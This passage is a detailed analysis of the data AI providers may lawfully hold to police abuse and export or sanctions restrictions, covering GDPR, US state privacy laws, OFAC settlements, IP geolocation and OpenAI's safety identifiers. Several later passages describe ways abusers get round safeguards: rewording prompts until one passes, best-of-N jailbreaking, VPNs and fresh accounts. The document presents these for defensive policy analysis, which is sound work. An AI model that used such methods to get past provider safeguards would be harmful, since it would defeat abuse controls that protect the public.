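But the provider would then have to show that the records are necessary, which is the weakest part of the plan. The June order applied to every foreign destination, so Anthropic had to cut off a user in Berlin whether she was German or American. Even with a complete list of European users' nationalities, Anthropic could not have kept any of them online.

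A different order could make nationality records useful. If the US government barred only Chinese citizens, wherever they lived, a provider that knew its Berlin users' nationalities could keep serving nearly all of them. Even then, the provider could wait until the order came, ask only users of the affected model whether they were Chinese citizens, and store the yes-or-no answer instead of a nationality.

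The June order took effect immediately, which is a serious argument for collecting the information early. But the provider could have the form and the checking software ready and collect the answers only when an order arrives. It would have to cut people off until they responded, which might take hours or days. Most users would only be inconvenienced, but a hospital or a power company could suffer much more. That risk is a reason to establish the status of a few critical customers in advance, but not to question hundreds of millions of people.

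Finally, the provider's interest has to outweigh the effect on its users. Nationality is not on Article 9's list of sensitive data, and in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a discrimination case, the Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. Still, a leaked list of Iranian or Russian users and their political questions could put people in danger. Few people who sign up for homework help would expect the company to hold such a list. The provider would also be collecting the information specifically to exclude people because of their nationality.

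In *Huber v Germany* (2008), the Court considered an objection by an Austrian living in Germany to the country's central register of foreigners. It accepted that Germany could use such a register to apply its residence rules, provided the register held only the data necessary for that. But Germany could not use it to fight crime while keeping no comparable register of its own citizens, because this discriminated against people from other EU countries. A private company does not have the same duties as a state, so *Huber* does not settle the matter, but it suggests that judges would closely examine a database that exists to single out foreigners.

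A European regulator would almost certainly reject the compulsory question. A voluntary one would have a better chance, as long as the provider explained why it was asking and users who declined lost nothing unless an order came. A provider could also require an answer from people who apply for a model that already has a nationality restriction. It would then have a present need for the answer and would ask only the people whose access depended on it.

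### State laws in the United States

Nationality records might have made the biggest difference to people in the United States. The GDPR does not normally protect them when they use an American service, and for many of them state law determines how much information a provider may demand.

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a company's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which the company collected it, or to another compatible purpose that the company has disclosed. The state's regulations direct companies to consider what consumers would reasonably expect, the minimum information needed for the purpose, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards. California classifies citizenship and immigration status as sensitive, so consumers can limit some uses of that information.

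The California rule gives a provider some discretion because the provider chooses and discloses the purpose of collection. It could disclose that it collects immigration status to prepare for export orders, and then argue that this is proportionate.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on October 1, 2025, is stricter because it lets a company collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain the specific product or service the consumer requested. The company may collect sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary for that purpose, even if the customer consents. Sensitive data includes biometric data, national origin, and citizenship or immigration status. For example, a provider does not need to know a customer's immigration status to help with a spreadsheet.

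Both laws make exceptions for security. In California, a company may use personal information to detect security incidents, resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, and protect people's physical safety, as long as the use is still necessary and proportionate. It may also refuse a user's request to delete information it needs for these purposes, such as the record of a ban. Maryland exempts work against security incidents, fraud, harassment and illegal activity, though the data must still be necessary and proportionate to that work. These exceptions cover a lot of abuse monitoring, but they don't cover a database of users' nationalities, because being a foreign national isn't among the threats they list.

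The laws also let companies comply with federal law, so the timing is crucial. On June 13, with Lutnick's order in force, Anthropic could have cited it as the reason for asking customers in Baltimore to prove their status. It could not have done so a week earlier, when there was no order to comply with. Burnside blamed the breadth of the shutdown on Anthropic's decision to design its service around privacy, but a different decision might have broken the law, at least in Maryland.

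Illinois has a separate law for biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, why, and for how long, and to get a written release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The act has no general exception for security or fraud prevention.

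People in Illinois can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, and damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. Even with that limit, a provider that negligently scanned the faces of 100,000 people in Illinois without a release could owe $100 million. The act does not count a photograph as a biometric identifier, so Illinois, like the EU, treats the template much more strictly than the selfie.

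### The Digital Omnibus

The European rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to establish that data is not necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. This could have exempted some coded identifiers from the GDPR when held by a company that could not decode them.

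The member states refused, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed negotiating position on October 21. According to White, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes). It would also let companies use sensitive data for biometric verification under new safeguards. If that part stays in the final law, providers may find it easier to match a selfie with an ID lawfully.

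The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. Its lawmakers presented a first draft report on July 13 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). But by early December, the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split inside its largest political group, the center-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing GDPR therefore still applies. None of the amendments that White describes would help a provider that wanted to record everyone's nationality.

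### Which safety data a provider may hold, and when

The table applies these rules to the data a provider would most want. Its entries are judgments about likely outcomes, because courts have ruled on very few of these questions for AI services.

| Data | When a provider may collect or keep it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Account number, email address, payment status | From the start | Few, if the provider deletes them when it no longer needs them |
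| IP addresses and device identifiers for security | From the start, for a limited time | The provider must show why it needs the period it chose |
| Classifier results | From the start, for a limited time | Some labels reveal health or politics |
| Full prompts and responses of all users | For a short time, with some legal doubt in Europe | Logs inevitably contain sensitive data |
| Full conversations of a flagged user | Once there is a flag, and for longer | A false flag affects an innocent person |
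| Identity document | Once there is a reason, such as signs that a banned user has returned | The provider should keep the result and not the image if the result is enough |
| Citizenship or immigration status | Once a law or order makes access depend on it | A US order is not a legal obligation under the GDPR |
| Face template | With explicit consent in the EU and a written release in Illinois | Users need another way to pass the check |
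| Every user's nationality, in case an order comes | Probably never in the EU or Maryland, and doubtful in California | The need is hypothetical and there are less intrusive alternatives |
| All conversations, indefinitely | Probably never in the EU | The provider has set no limit on time or type |

Providers can act against individual abusers with little difficulty under these rules. The data they need most, such as an account number and a classifier result, is among the easiest to justify collecting, and once a user is flagged, the provider has a reason to collect more about that user. Orders to restrict a whole class of people are harder to prepare for, because the provider often has no good reason to ask who belongs to the class until the order arrives. If the order takes effect at once, the provider may have to cut off everyone while it finds out who belongs.

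## How well can a provider restrict users by country?

A provider can look up a user's apparent country without asking, because every request arrives with an IP address that software can match to a country in milliseconds. This makes location much easier to restrict than nationality or immigration status. American companies also have a long-standing legal reason to check location, since US sanctions forbid them to serve people in certain places. But an IP address shows only where a connection seems to come from, and companies that rely on it have often blocked the wrong people.

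### Sanctions and customers a company barely knows

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces embargoes on entire countries and regions, such as Cuba, Iran and Crimea. It also keeps a list of sanctioned people and organizations, known as Specially Designated Nationals. Without a license, a US company generally may not serve anyone in an embargoed place or anyone on the list. For some services, OFAC issues a general license, a standing permission that companies can use without applying.

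Wilson Sonsini's *New OFAC Guidance Raises the Stakes for Crypto Industry* explains that civil liability for sanctions violations is strict. The same is generally true under the export rules. According to Heifetz, Casey and colleagues, no law explicitly requires companies to check names against the sanctions list or block IP addresses, but strict liability makes both necessary in practice.

Checking names works only if the company has real names, and many online services ask for little more than an email address. Staff can also mishandle a correct match. At Interactive Brokers, an online broker with millions of customers, software flagged a man sanctioned over corruption in Venezuela, but an employee dismissed the alert as a false positive. OFAC (2025) also found that the firm took more than a month to block another customer whom its software had correctly flagged, and processed two transfers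 worth about $339,000 in the meantime.

### Location, residence, nationality and ownership

US sanctions on Iran depend mainly on where people are or ordinarily live, so an American company can usually serve an Iranian citizen living in Toronto but not a Canadian visiting Tehran until she leaves. Under OFAC's "50 Percent Rule", sanctions on a listed person or organization also cover any company it owns by half or more, so the American company cannot serve a Dubai company that belongs to a sanctioned Iranian bank. The embargo on Cuba also covers Cuban nationals, although it exempts those who have settled abroad.

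No single signal reveals all of these facts.

| Signal | What it shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Rough location of the connection | VPNs, roaming phones and database errors |
| Billing country | Where a bank issued the card | People keep cards when they move, and free users have none |
| Phone country code | Where an operator issued the number | People keep numbers when they move, and can rent foreign ones |
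| Self-declared country | What the user claims | Users lie or forget to update it |
| Proof of address | Residence when the company checked | It does not show where the person is today |
| Passport | Nationality | It says little about location or residence |
| Company register | Place of incorporation, sometimes owners | Other companies can stand between a firm and its real owner |

The signals can disagree even when they are all correct. More than 200 Interactive Brokers customers made nearly 12,000 transactions from Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. The vast majority had given the firm information showing that they lived elsewhere, and that may well have been true. OFAC still treated the transactions as apparent violations because the customers seemed to be in a sanctioned place when they made them.

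### The accuracy of IP geolocation

Companies sell databases that assign blocks of IP addresses to countries, using registration records, network measurements and other sources. MaxMind, one of the largest vendors, has reported 99.8% accuracy at country level in its own tests. Independent researchers have found such databases much less reliable for routers, but this matters less for a provider, which mostly needs to locate people's home and phone connections.

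Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 100,000 of them in embargoed places, and its database gives the correct country for 99.8% of all users. The provider fails to block 200 people in embargoed places. The database also gives the wrong country for about 200,000 other users. If it places one in a hundred of those under embargo, the provider wrongly blocks about 2,000 people, or 0.002% of its users, which is a very low rate compared with the alternatives.

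Providers miss many more users when people use VPNs, which route traffic through a server elsewhere so that the provider sees the server's address. If a fifth of the 100,000 users in embargoed places used a VPN to appear somewhere else, the provider would miss about 20,000 of them instead of 200, and a better database would hardly help. The server also may not be in the country the VPN service advertises. In 2018, Weinberg and colleagues tested 2,269 servers belonging to seven VPN and proxy services and found that at least a third were in a different country from the one advertised.

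Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021) summarizes OFAC's 2021 guidance for cryptocurrency companies. The guidance recommends checking IP addresses against lists of known VPN servers. It also suggests looking for "improbable logins", such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. Blocking every VPN would cut off many people who use one for work or privacy. Spotting an improbable login is more precise and takes little data, because the provider needs only the country and time of each user's last login.

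Enforcing sanctions on part of a country requires location data more precise than the country. A country-level lookup cannot distinguish Crimea, a region of Ukraine, from Kyiv. Interactive Brokers left Crimea off its blocking list until May 2019, and then omitted Sevastopol, one of Crimea's main cities, for another two years.

### Settlements over location data that companies already held

OFAC has repeatedly penalized companies that had their customers' IP addresses and did not use them to enforce sanctions. BitGo, which provides digital wallets for cryptocurrency, recorded IP addresses to protect its customers' logins. Until April 2018, people could open an account with just a name and an email address. BitGo then began asking new customers for their country, but generally did not verify their answers. OFAC (2020) concluded that BitGo had "reason to know" that some users were in Crimea,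 Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, because it already had their IP addresses. The company paid $98,830 over 183 transactions worth only $9,127.79 in total.

BitPay, which lets shops accept cryptocurrency, carefully screened the shops but did not properly screen their buyers. It sometimes received the buyers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and from November 2017 their IP addresses as well. OFAC (2021) wrote that BitPay had "sufficient information to screen those customers". BitPay paid $507,375 because of 2,102 transactions worth about $129,000. It responded by asking for more data, and buyers now have to supply photo ID and a selfie to pay an invoice of $3,000 or more.

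Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, checked customers' IP addresses only when they opened an account. Some customers signed up outside Iran and later traded from Iran. Kraken reported the problem itself and paid $362,158.70 for 826 transactions worth about $1.7 million. OFAC (2022) also required it to spend $100,000 on better controls and warned that checking location only at sign-up is risky.

A company can also collect the right data but misread it. TradeStation, a Florida brokerage, had two layers of location checks. New software for its mobile app made one layer look up the address of TradeStation's own US server instead of the user's, so everyone appeared to be in the United States. An employee then turned off the other layer to install an update and forgot to turn it back on for almost a year. OFAC (2026) settled the case for $1,110,661, although TradeStation had earned less than $2,000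 from the 481 trades at issue. An AI provider faces a similar problem when requests come through a customer's server.

These were mostly financial companies, but software companies are not exempt. Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million in 2023, partly because it sold software through resellers without finding out who the final customers were.

### When holding a signal creates a duty to act on it

After the BitGo case, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) advised developers subject to US sanctions law to use location data for sanctions compliance if they collect it for any reason. The firm considered it unclear whether developers must collect location data just for that purpose. This seems to favor companies that collect no location data, since they could not be accused of ignoring it.

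The reward is small, however, because a company remains strictly liable for serving someone in Iran whether or not it has data showing where that person is. OFAC has also moved closer to expecting companies to collect the data. In its 2025 settlement with ShapeShift, a defunct cryptocurrency exchange, OFAC noted that IP addresses were the "only available indicator" of location the company had collected, and stressed that companies should ensure that such data is "gathered and employed using a risk-based approach". In the Interactive Brokers settlement, OFAC similarly recommended obtaining and using all available information about location. OFAC (2025) reduced ShapeShift's fine from a starting figure of $39.5 million to $750,000, mainly because the company had little money left.

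These are settlements and guidance, and no court has decided how far the duty goes. But an AI provider always receives its users' IP addresses, so a claim that it didn't know where they were would be especially weak. It would repeat BitGo's mistake if it logged addresses to stop hackers but ignored the ones in Iran.

A provider that looks up the country when a request arrives and then discards the IP address can meet much of this duty, but it could not find its mistakes later. TradeStation found its 481 trades by reviewing past transactions and their IP addresses. Because it reported them voluntarily, OFAC began its penalty calculation at half their value. If TradeStation had saved only the country its faulty software reported, its records would have shown American users.

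What people write may also reveal their location. Exodus, a digital wallet company, required users to accept terms of use that banned anyone in an embargoed country. Yet its support staff helped people who told them they were in Iran, and advised some to use a VPN to get around another company's blocking. Exodus agreed to settle for $3,103,360, and OFAC (2025) emphasized that companies should screen for information such as a customer's statement about where they are.

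People often tell chatbots where they are. Read literally, OFAC's advice to screen "all available information" could mean that a provider should search its stored conversations for users in Tehran. OFAC would probably not go that far, since it also tells companies to match their controls to their risks, and a mention of Tehran is poor evidence that a user lives there. A provider that did not store conversations would not have to decide whether to search them.

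### Slack's closures and GitHub's restrictions

In December 2018, the workplace messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it associated with embargoed countries. Many of them lived in Canada, the United States or Europe and had only visited Iran or another embargoed country. Some concluded that Slack was targeting Iranians. Slack replied that it had no information about its users' nationality or ethnicity and that an update to its geolocation system had caused the closures.

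Slack apologized and restored accounts. It then adopted a narrower rule, which was to block connections from embargoed countries but restore travelers' access once they left. Slack had treated an old location as a current residence, a mistake it could not have made if it had kept no location history. The extra data therefore made the restriction less accurate.

In July 2019, GitHub, where programmers store and share code, blocked users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from private projects and paid services but still let them use public projects. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company based the restrictions on location and residence, not nationality. Users flagged by mistake could appeal, but they had to provide information to verify their case. An error in a simple signal can therefore lead a company to ask innocent people for much more personal data.

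In January 2021 GitHub announced that OFAC had granted it a license to offer all its services in Iran, after about two years of effort. The license solved the problem for developers in Iran without requiring GitHub to know anything more about them.

### How much of the internet is blocked in sanctioned countries?

Several research groups have measured how often websites block visitors because of their country, a practice called geoblocking. *403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) tested 10,000 popular sites from 177 countries and found the highest rates in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia, especially for finance and banking sites. Sites also block countries for reasons other than sanctions. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) found sites that were available in the United States but not in parts of Africa and Pakistan, and some sites attributed this to fraud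 or to not shipping there.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, made the most detailed study of Cuba. They surveyed ten Cuban internet users about the services they couldn't reach. They then tried to load 10,093 domains, nearly all from a list of the most popular ones, through a volunteer's home connection. A page may fail to load in Cuba because the government censors it, because the network is poor, or because the site refuses Cuban visitors. To tell these causes apart, the researchers traced how far each failed connection got and read the error pages.

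The Cuban study identified 546 domains that geoblocked Cuba, about 5% of those tested. Of these, 88% gave visitors no useful explanation, and some returned the code that normally means a page has loaded successfully. McDonald and colleagues had found only 66 such sites among their 10,000, but they looked only for block pages from certain hosting networks, so the difference doesn't show that geoblocking grew eightfold. The Cuban study is also limited because it relied on a single connection, and its measurements date from May 2022.

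Much of this blocking goes beyond what the law requires. OFAC has general licenses for many free internet services and online courses in Cuba. Yet *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) found that Zoom, Spotify and the free version of the coding school Codecademy blocked Cubans. So did bioRxiv, a nonprofit archive of biology papers that anyone can normally read without an account. Oppenheimer and colleagues see no circumstance in which sanctions should apply to bioRxiv.

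The licenses are complicated, which partly explains the blocking. A company may sell many online services to ordinary Cubans but not to certain government and Communist Party officials. OFAC clarified in May 2024 that companies "may reasonably rely" on information customers give them in the ordinary course of business to identify those officials. A company can therefore exclude officials without checking everyone's documents, but many still block all eleven million Cubans. OFAC treated BitGo more strictly, probably because BitGo already held data that contradicted its customers' answers.

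Their incentives make this a rational choice. OFAC can fine a company for serving even one person it should have refused, but nobody fines it for wrongly refusing thousands. The risk of any one company being caught is probably small, since Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counts 14 public settlements and penalties in 2025. But BitGo paid more than ten times the value of the transactions involved, and most companies would earn very little from Cuban customers. *Time* reported that confusion over the rules had led many American platforms to withdraw from Cuba abruptly. Better location data cannot fix this, because the companies already know that these users are in Cuba. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend clearer rules, including an explicit statement that companies may offer the free version of a paid service.

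### AI providers' lists of supported countries

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where people may use their products. Neither list includes China or Russia. The United States has no general embargo on either country, so the lists reflect the companies' own decisions as well as sanctions. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic to its API from countries not on its list.

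A provider can quickly block access from a country, even one it normally serves. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in the spring of 2023, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT only in Italy. Some people there got around the block with VPNs. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI only had to exclude connections from one country, so it did not need proof of anyone's nationality.

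Users can also easily evade country lists by using a reseller, a foreign phone number or, at larger scale, a network of fraudulent accounts. Companies can get around them legally. A Chinese company, for example, can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, which then signs up with a genuine Singaporean address, bank card and IP address.

In September 2025, Anthropic banned companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not support. It argued that such companies may have to share data with their home governments or cooperate with intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

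Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 80% of a Singapore software firm. The Beijing company controls the Singapore firm through the holding company, even though multiplying the two shares gives it only 48%, just under Anthropic's limit. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule would count the majority at each step. Anthropic's rule is also about control, so it would probably exclude the firm too. An equal joint venture is less clear, because OFAC's rule covers ownership of exactly half, while Anthropic's figure is more than half.

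The signals a provider collects automatically would not reveal who owns a customer. Anthropic has to ask customers or buy the information from a company that researches ownership, and the answers can arrive late. Interactive Brokers processed 18 trades in the shares of a Chinese irrigation company because it had not yet learned that a sanctioned organization owned at least half of the company. Still, an ownership rule intrudes little on individuals' privacy, because the provider needs to know about a business customer's parent companies but not its employees' nationalities.

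### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make companies that rent out computing power, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, find out which customers are foreign and verify their identities. The companies would have to keep foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. A separate part of the rule would require them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

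The proposal was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identification requirement did not depend on that order, because it was based mainly on an earlier one from January 2021.

Commerce could have exempted cloud companies that ran an approved program to detect and deter abuse. A company could then have chosen between identifying its foreign customers and monitoring more closely for harmful activity, which also requires data.

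The rule would probably not have applied directly to a chatbot, because it covered services on which customers can run software they choose. But if it had been in force in June 2026, the cloud platforms that sold Claude Fable 5 would have had some record of which account holders were foreign. They would not have had a record of who worked for their American customers or used those customers' apps.

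## How can a provider block one end user of another company's app?

To block one end user of an app, a provider has to know which of the app's requests come from the same person. Suppose a tutoring company builds its app on an OpenAI model. When a student types a question, the company's server forwards it to OpenAI with an API key, a secret code that identifies the company. Questions from thousands of students arrive with the same key and the IP address of the company's server. OpenAI's classifiers can flag a suspicious question, but OpenAI can't tell whether ten suspicious questions came from one student or from ten.

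The tutoring company can solve this by sending OpenAI a unique, meaningless code for each student that stays the same over time. Names would also work, but OpenAI only needs to recognize the same student again. In terms of the grouping argument, the codes split one large group of users into groups of one.

### How OpenAI's safety identifier works

OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier. The app company usually makes it by hashing a username or email address. A hash function turns text into a random-looking string of characters, and the same text always produces the same string. A student who logs in with the same email address therefore has the same code every day, and OpenAI never receives the address. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, an app can send a session ID for people who have not logged in.

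The company's server attaches the code to every request. OpenAI's classifiers sort the requests by risk, and OpenAI can link the results to a particular code. It can delay suspicious answers, and when it is highly confident of a violation, it can block the code so that every later request with it returns an error. OpenAI can also send warnings and deactivation notices about a code to the app company's support staff, who are usually the only people who can look up the user and ask for an explanation.

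If an app company sends no codes and its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization's access to the model.

OpenAI currently blocks codes for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and has a separate procedure for hacking. When it suspects hacking, it may suspend the whole organization's access, or only the affected user's if the app sends codes. These suspensions last seven days, but a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access sooner.

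OpenAI also uses the codes for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). It can do this because a provider can count the flags against each code without keeping the conversations. OpenAI also blocks individual requests for these customers, sometimes partway through an answer.

### An app with 10,000 end users

Suppose the tutoring app has 10,000 end users, and three of them keep asking for help with malware. Each week, OpenAI's classifiers flag 50 requests from each of the three, so OpenAI sees 150 flagged requests from the company.

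Without codes, OpenAI can't tell whether these requests came from three persistent abusers or from 150 curious students who each asked once. It can refuse the requests one by one, but the three abusers can keep rewording them until something gets through. It can exclude the abusers only by suspending the company, which also cuts off the other 9,997 users, an over-blocking rate of 100%.

With codes, OpenAI sees that three of them have 50 flags each and blocks those three, so the over-blocking and under-blocking rates are both zero. The codes also improve detection, since 50 flags from one person are much stronger evidence of abuse than one flag each from 50 people.

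Real classifiers make mistakes. Suppose that 20 students on a cybersecurity course also get many flags, and that human reviewers clear 15 of them. OpenAI then blocks the other five innocent students along with the three abusers, and the over-blocking rate is 5/9,997, or 0.05%.

The codes are much less effective if the app doesn't require an account. An abuser who hasn't logged in can often get a new session ID by clearing the browser's cookies, so a block may last only a few minutes. The app's company could prevent this by making everyone register, which OpenAI generally recommends. OpenAI adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. OpenAI can hold very little data about end users partly because app companies hold more.

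### Why blocks miss abusers and trap innocent users

Safety identifiers are optional, and a provider cannot easily check whether the codes it receives correspond to real people. If a programming mistake gives every user the same code, blocking one abuser blocks everyone. If the app generates a new code for every request, no code collects enough flags to stand out. A dishonest company might do this deliberately to protect its worst customers. OpenAI can still count the flags for the organization as a whole, and it warns that an organization with repeated violations can lose its access entirely. That threat also gives honest companies a good reason to send accurate codes.

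A blocked person can also open a new account with a different email address, which produces a different code. OpenAI tells app companies to prevent this but leaves the method to them. For example, they could refuse any new account that uses a blocked user's payment card. Some anonymous credentials can also keep people's identities hidden while stopping them from registering twice.

Developers can accidentally send some requests without codes because the codes don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions. If the tutoring company sends codes with text requests and later adds image generation, it must send the same codes with the image requests. For voice conversations, the user's browser may connect to OpenAI directly with a temporary key. The company's server can attach the code when it requests that key, which ties the code to the session.

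A blocked code stays blocked, which is the worst problem for innocent users. In June 2026, OpenAI told developers that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and the sentence was still in its guidance in late November. If OpenAI blocks a biology student by mistake, it therefore cannot restore her code, even if the tutoring company proves she did nothing wrong. The company could give her a new code, but to OpenAI this might look just like helping a banned user return.

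The word "currently" suggests that OpenAI hasn't built a way to appeal yet, not that it has decided against one. It should build one soon. Help with a biological weapon could do more harm than help with most hacking, which justifies blocking people on weaker evidence. But weaker evidence leads to more mistakes, which makes a way to reverse them more important.

### Matching a hash to a person

Although nobody can run a good hash function backward to recover an email address from its code, anyone can hash a list of known addresses and look for a match. A modern graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes a second, so hashing even every email address ever leaked would not take long. An investigator who already suspects someone needs to hash only that person's address.

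The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed data as anonymous. Its former chief technologist, Ed Felten, had shown in 2012 that he could find the Social Security number behind a hash in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. The FTC estimates that this now takes seconds. It cites its case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service that sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. The FTC alleged that Facebook undid the hashing, learned who was seeking counseling, and used this to target advertisements.

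OpenAI could do the same thing by hashing the email addresses of ChatGPT account holders to see which of them also use the tutoring app. There is no evidence that it does so. A thief who stole both sets of data could also make the same match.

The app company can partly remedy this by adding a salt, a random piece of text, to each address before hashing it. This makes precomputed lists of hashes useless. But a thief who steals the salt along with the hashes can still test guesses by adding the salt to each one before hashing it.

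A keyed hash is better because the result depends on a secret key as well as the address:

code = HMAC(secret key, email address)

HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a hash function. Without the key, neither OpenAI nor someone who steals its logs can test a guess about whose code it is. The app company has to keep the key secret and avoid changing it carelessly, because a new key gives every user a new code and OpenAI's existing blocks no longer match anyone. A company can avoid managing a key by giving each account a random number and sending that instead.

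| Code the app sends | Who can match it to an email address? | How can a blocked user get a new code? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of an email address | Anyone who guesses the address | Register with another address |
| Keyed hash of an email address | Anyone with the key | Register with another address |
| Random number stored with the account | Anyone with the app company's records | Open another account |
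| Session ID | Often nobody | Start another session |

Keyed hashes are a better choice than plain hashes, even though plain hashes can help catch some abusers. If two apps hash the same email address in the same way, they send the same code, so the provider could recognize an abuser who moves from one app to the other. Keyed hashes prevent this because each app has its own key. But an abuser can easily use a second email address, while most honest people use the same one everywhere, so plain hashes would mainly help the provider follow innocent people from app to app.

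### Is a safety identifier personal data?

Under EU law, the same code can be personal data for one company and not for another. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, for comments. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the advisory firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the people who had commented.

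Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed and argued that coded data remains personal data as long as somebody holds the key. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte.

The Court rejected the Supervisor's general rule. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The case was about a regulation for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR. No court decided whether Deloitte could identify anyone, because both sides withdrew after the case returned to a lower court, according to Digital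 Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*.

A safety identifier is therefore personal data for the tutoring company, which knows whose code it is. If the code is a plain hash of an email address, it is almost certainly personal data for OpenAI too, because OpenAI can hash the addresses it already holds and look for a match.

It is less clear whether a keyed hash is personal data. OpenAI couldn't identify anyone from the code alone, but it receives the code together with the person's prompts. People put their names, employers and illnesses in prompts, and a code that links months of prompts makes the writer much easier to identify. Deloitte, by contrast, received only short comments, and the SRB had removed the duplicates. A provider should therefore assume that even a well-made safety identifier is personal data when the provider holds it.

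European regulators seem to be moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on when data is anonymous. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that when a company only processes data on behalf of another, whether the data is anonymous under the draft depends on the other company's point of view. When a provider handles requests on an app company's behalf, the codes would then be personal data for both. A contractual promise by the provider not to identify anyone would not by itself change this. One of the draft's tests for anonymity is whether the data isolates one person's record, which a safety identifier is designed to do.

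None of this makes safety identifiers unlawful, since stopping abuse is a legitimate interest and a code is much less intrusive than a name. But the app company has to tell its users that the provider will receive their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that this duty arises when an organization collects the data, even if the data won't be personal for the recipient.

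### Anthropic's user profiles and Vercel's gateway

Anthropic also lets app companies send a code for each end user, and recommends hashing. It writes in *API Safeguards Tools* that the codes let it "more precisely pinpoint violations". It advises app companies to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves, and doesn't promise in that document to suspend only the user involved.

Anthropic is also testing a more detailed record called a user profile. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists optional fields for an end user's country, account status and sign-up date, and for hashes of their name and email address. The app company creates the profile once and sends its ID with each request. A profile can also record whether Anthropic has granted the user extra trust for cybersecurity work, so Anthropic could use profiles both to block abusers and to give selected people more access.

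The country field could help with a geographic restriction, since the IP address of the app's server doesn't show where its users are. But Anthropic's *User Profiles* says that Anthropic does not verify these details, so they are only as reliable as the app company's records. Anthropic could use the email hash to recognize the same person in different apps only if those apps hashed addresses in the same way, but then anyone who knew the method could test guesses at the address behind a hash.

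Some apps use several providers through a gateway, a service that passes each request to the model the app selects. The web hosting company Vercel runs one, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an app can set one code for each user, which the gateway passes to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If the gateway switches providers because one is unavailable, the code goes with the request. All three providers can therefore receive the same code for the same person, which would make it easier for them to combine their records if they ever shared them.

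A gateway can also introduce errors. *AI Gateway*, a bug report on Vercel's forum, describes the gateway sending OpenAI a code meant for Anthropic. OpenAI rejected the code because it was longer than 64 characters, and the gateway then retried the request under Vercel's own OpenAI account. The app kept working, so its developers had no obvious sign that the gateway had switched accounts.

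## Which abuse can be detected only if records are kept?

A provider can catch a lot of abuse without keeping records, because a classifier can check each request before the model answers it. A single request for working ransomware, for example, is enough to identify abuse. AI companies argue that they can detect other abuse only by comparing many requests, sessions or accounts. The cases they published in 2025 and 2026 mostly support this claim, but in some of them payment details and IP addresses were at least as useful as stored conversations.

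### Counting flags across requests

Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for its strongest models for 30 days. One reason, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to a prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. Another is that espionage and data extortion campaigns can be detected only when classifiers can look across many requests.

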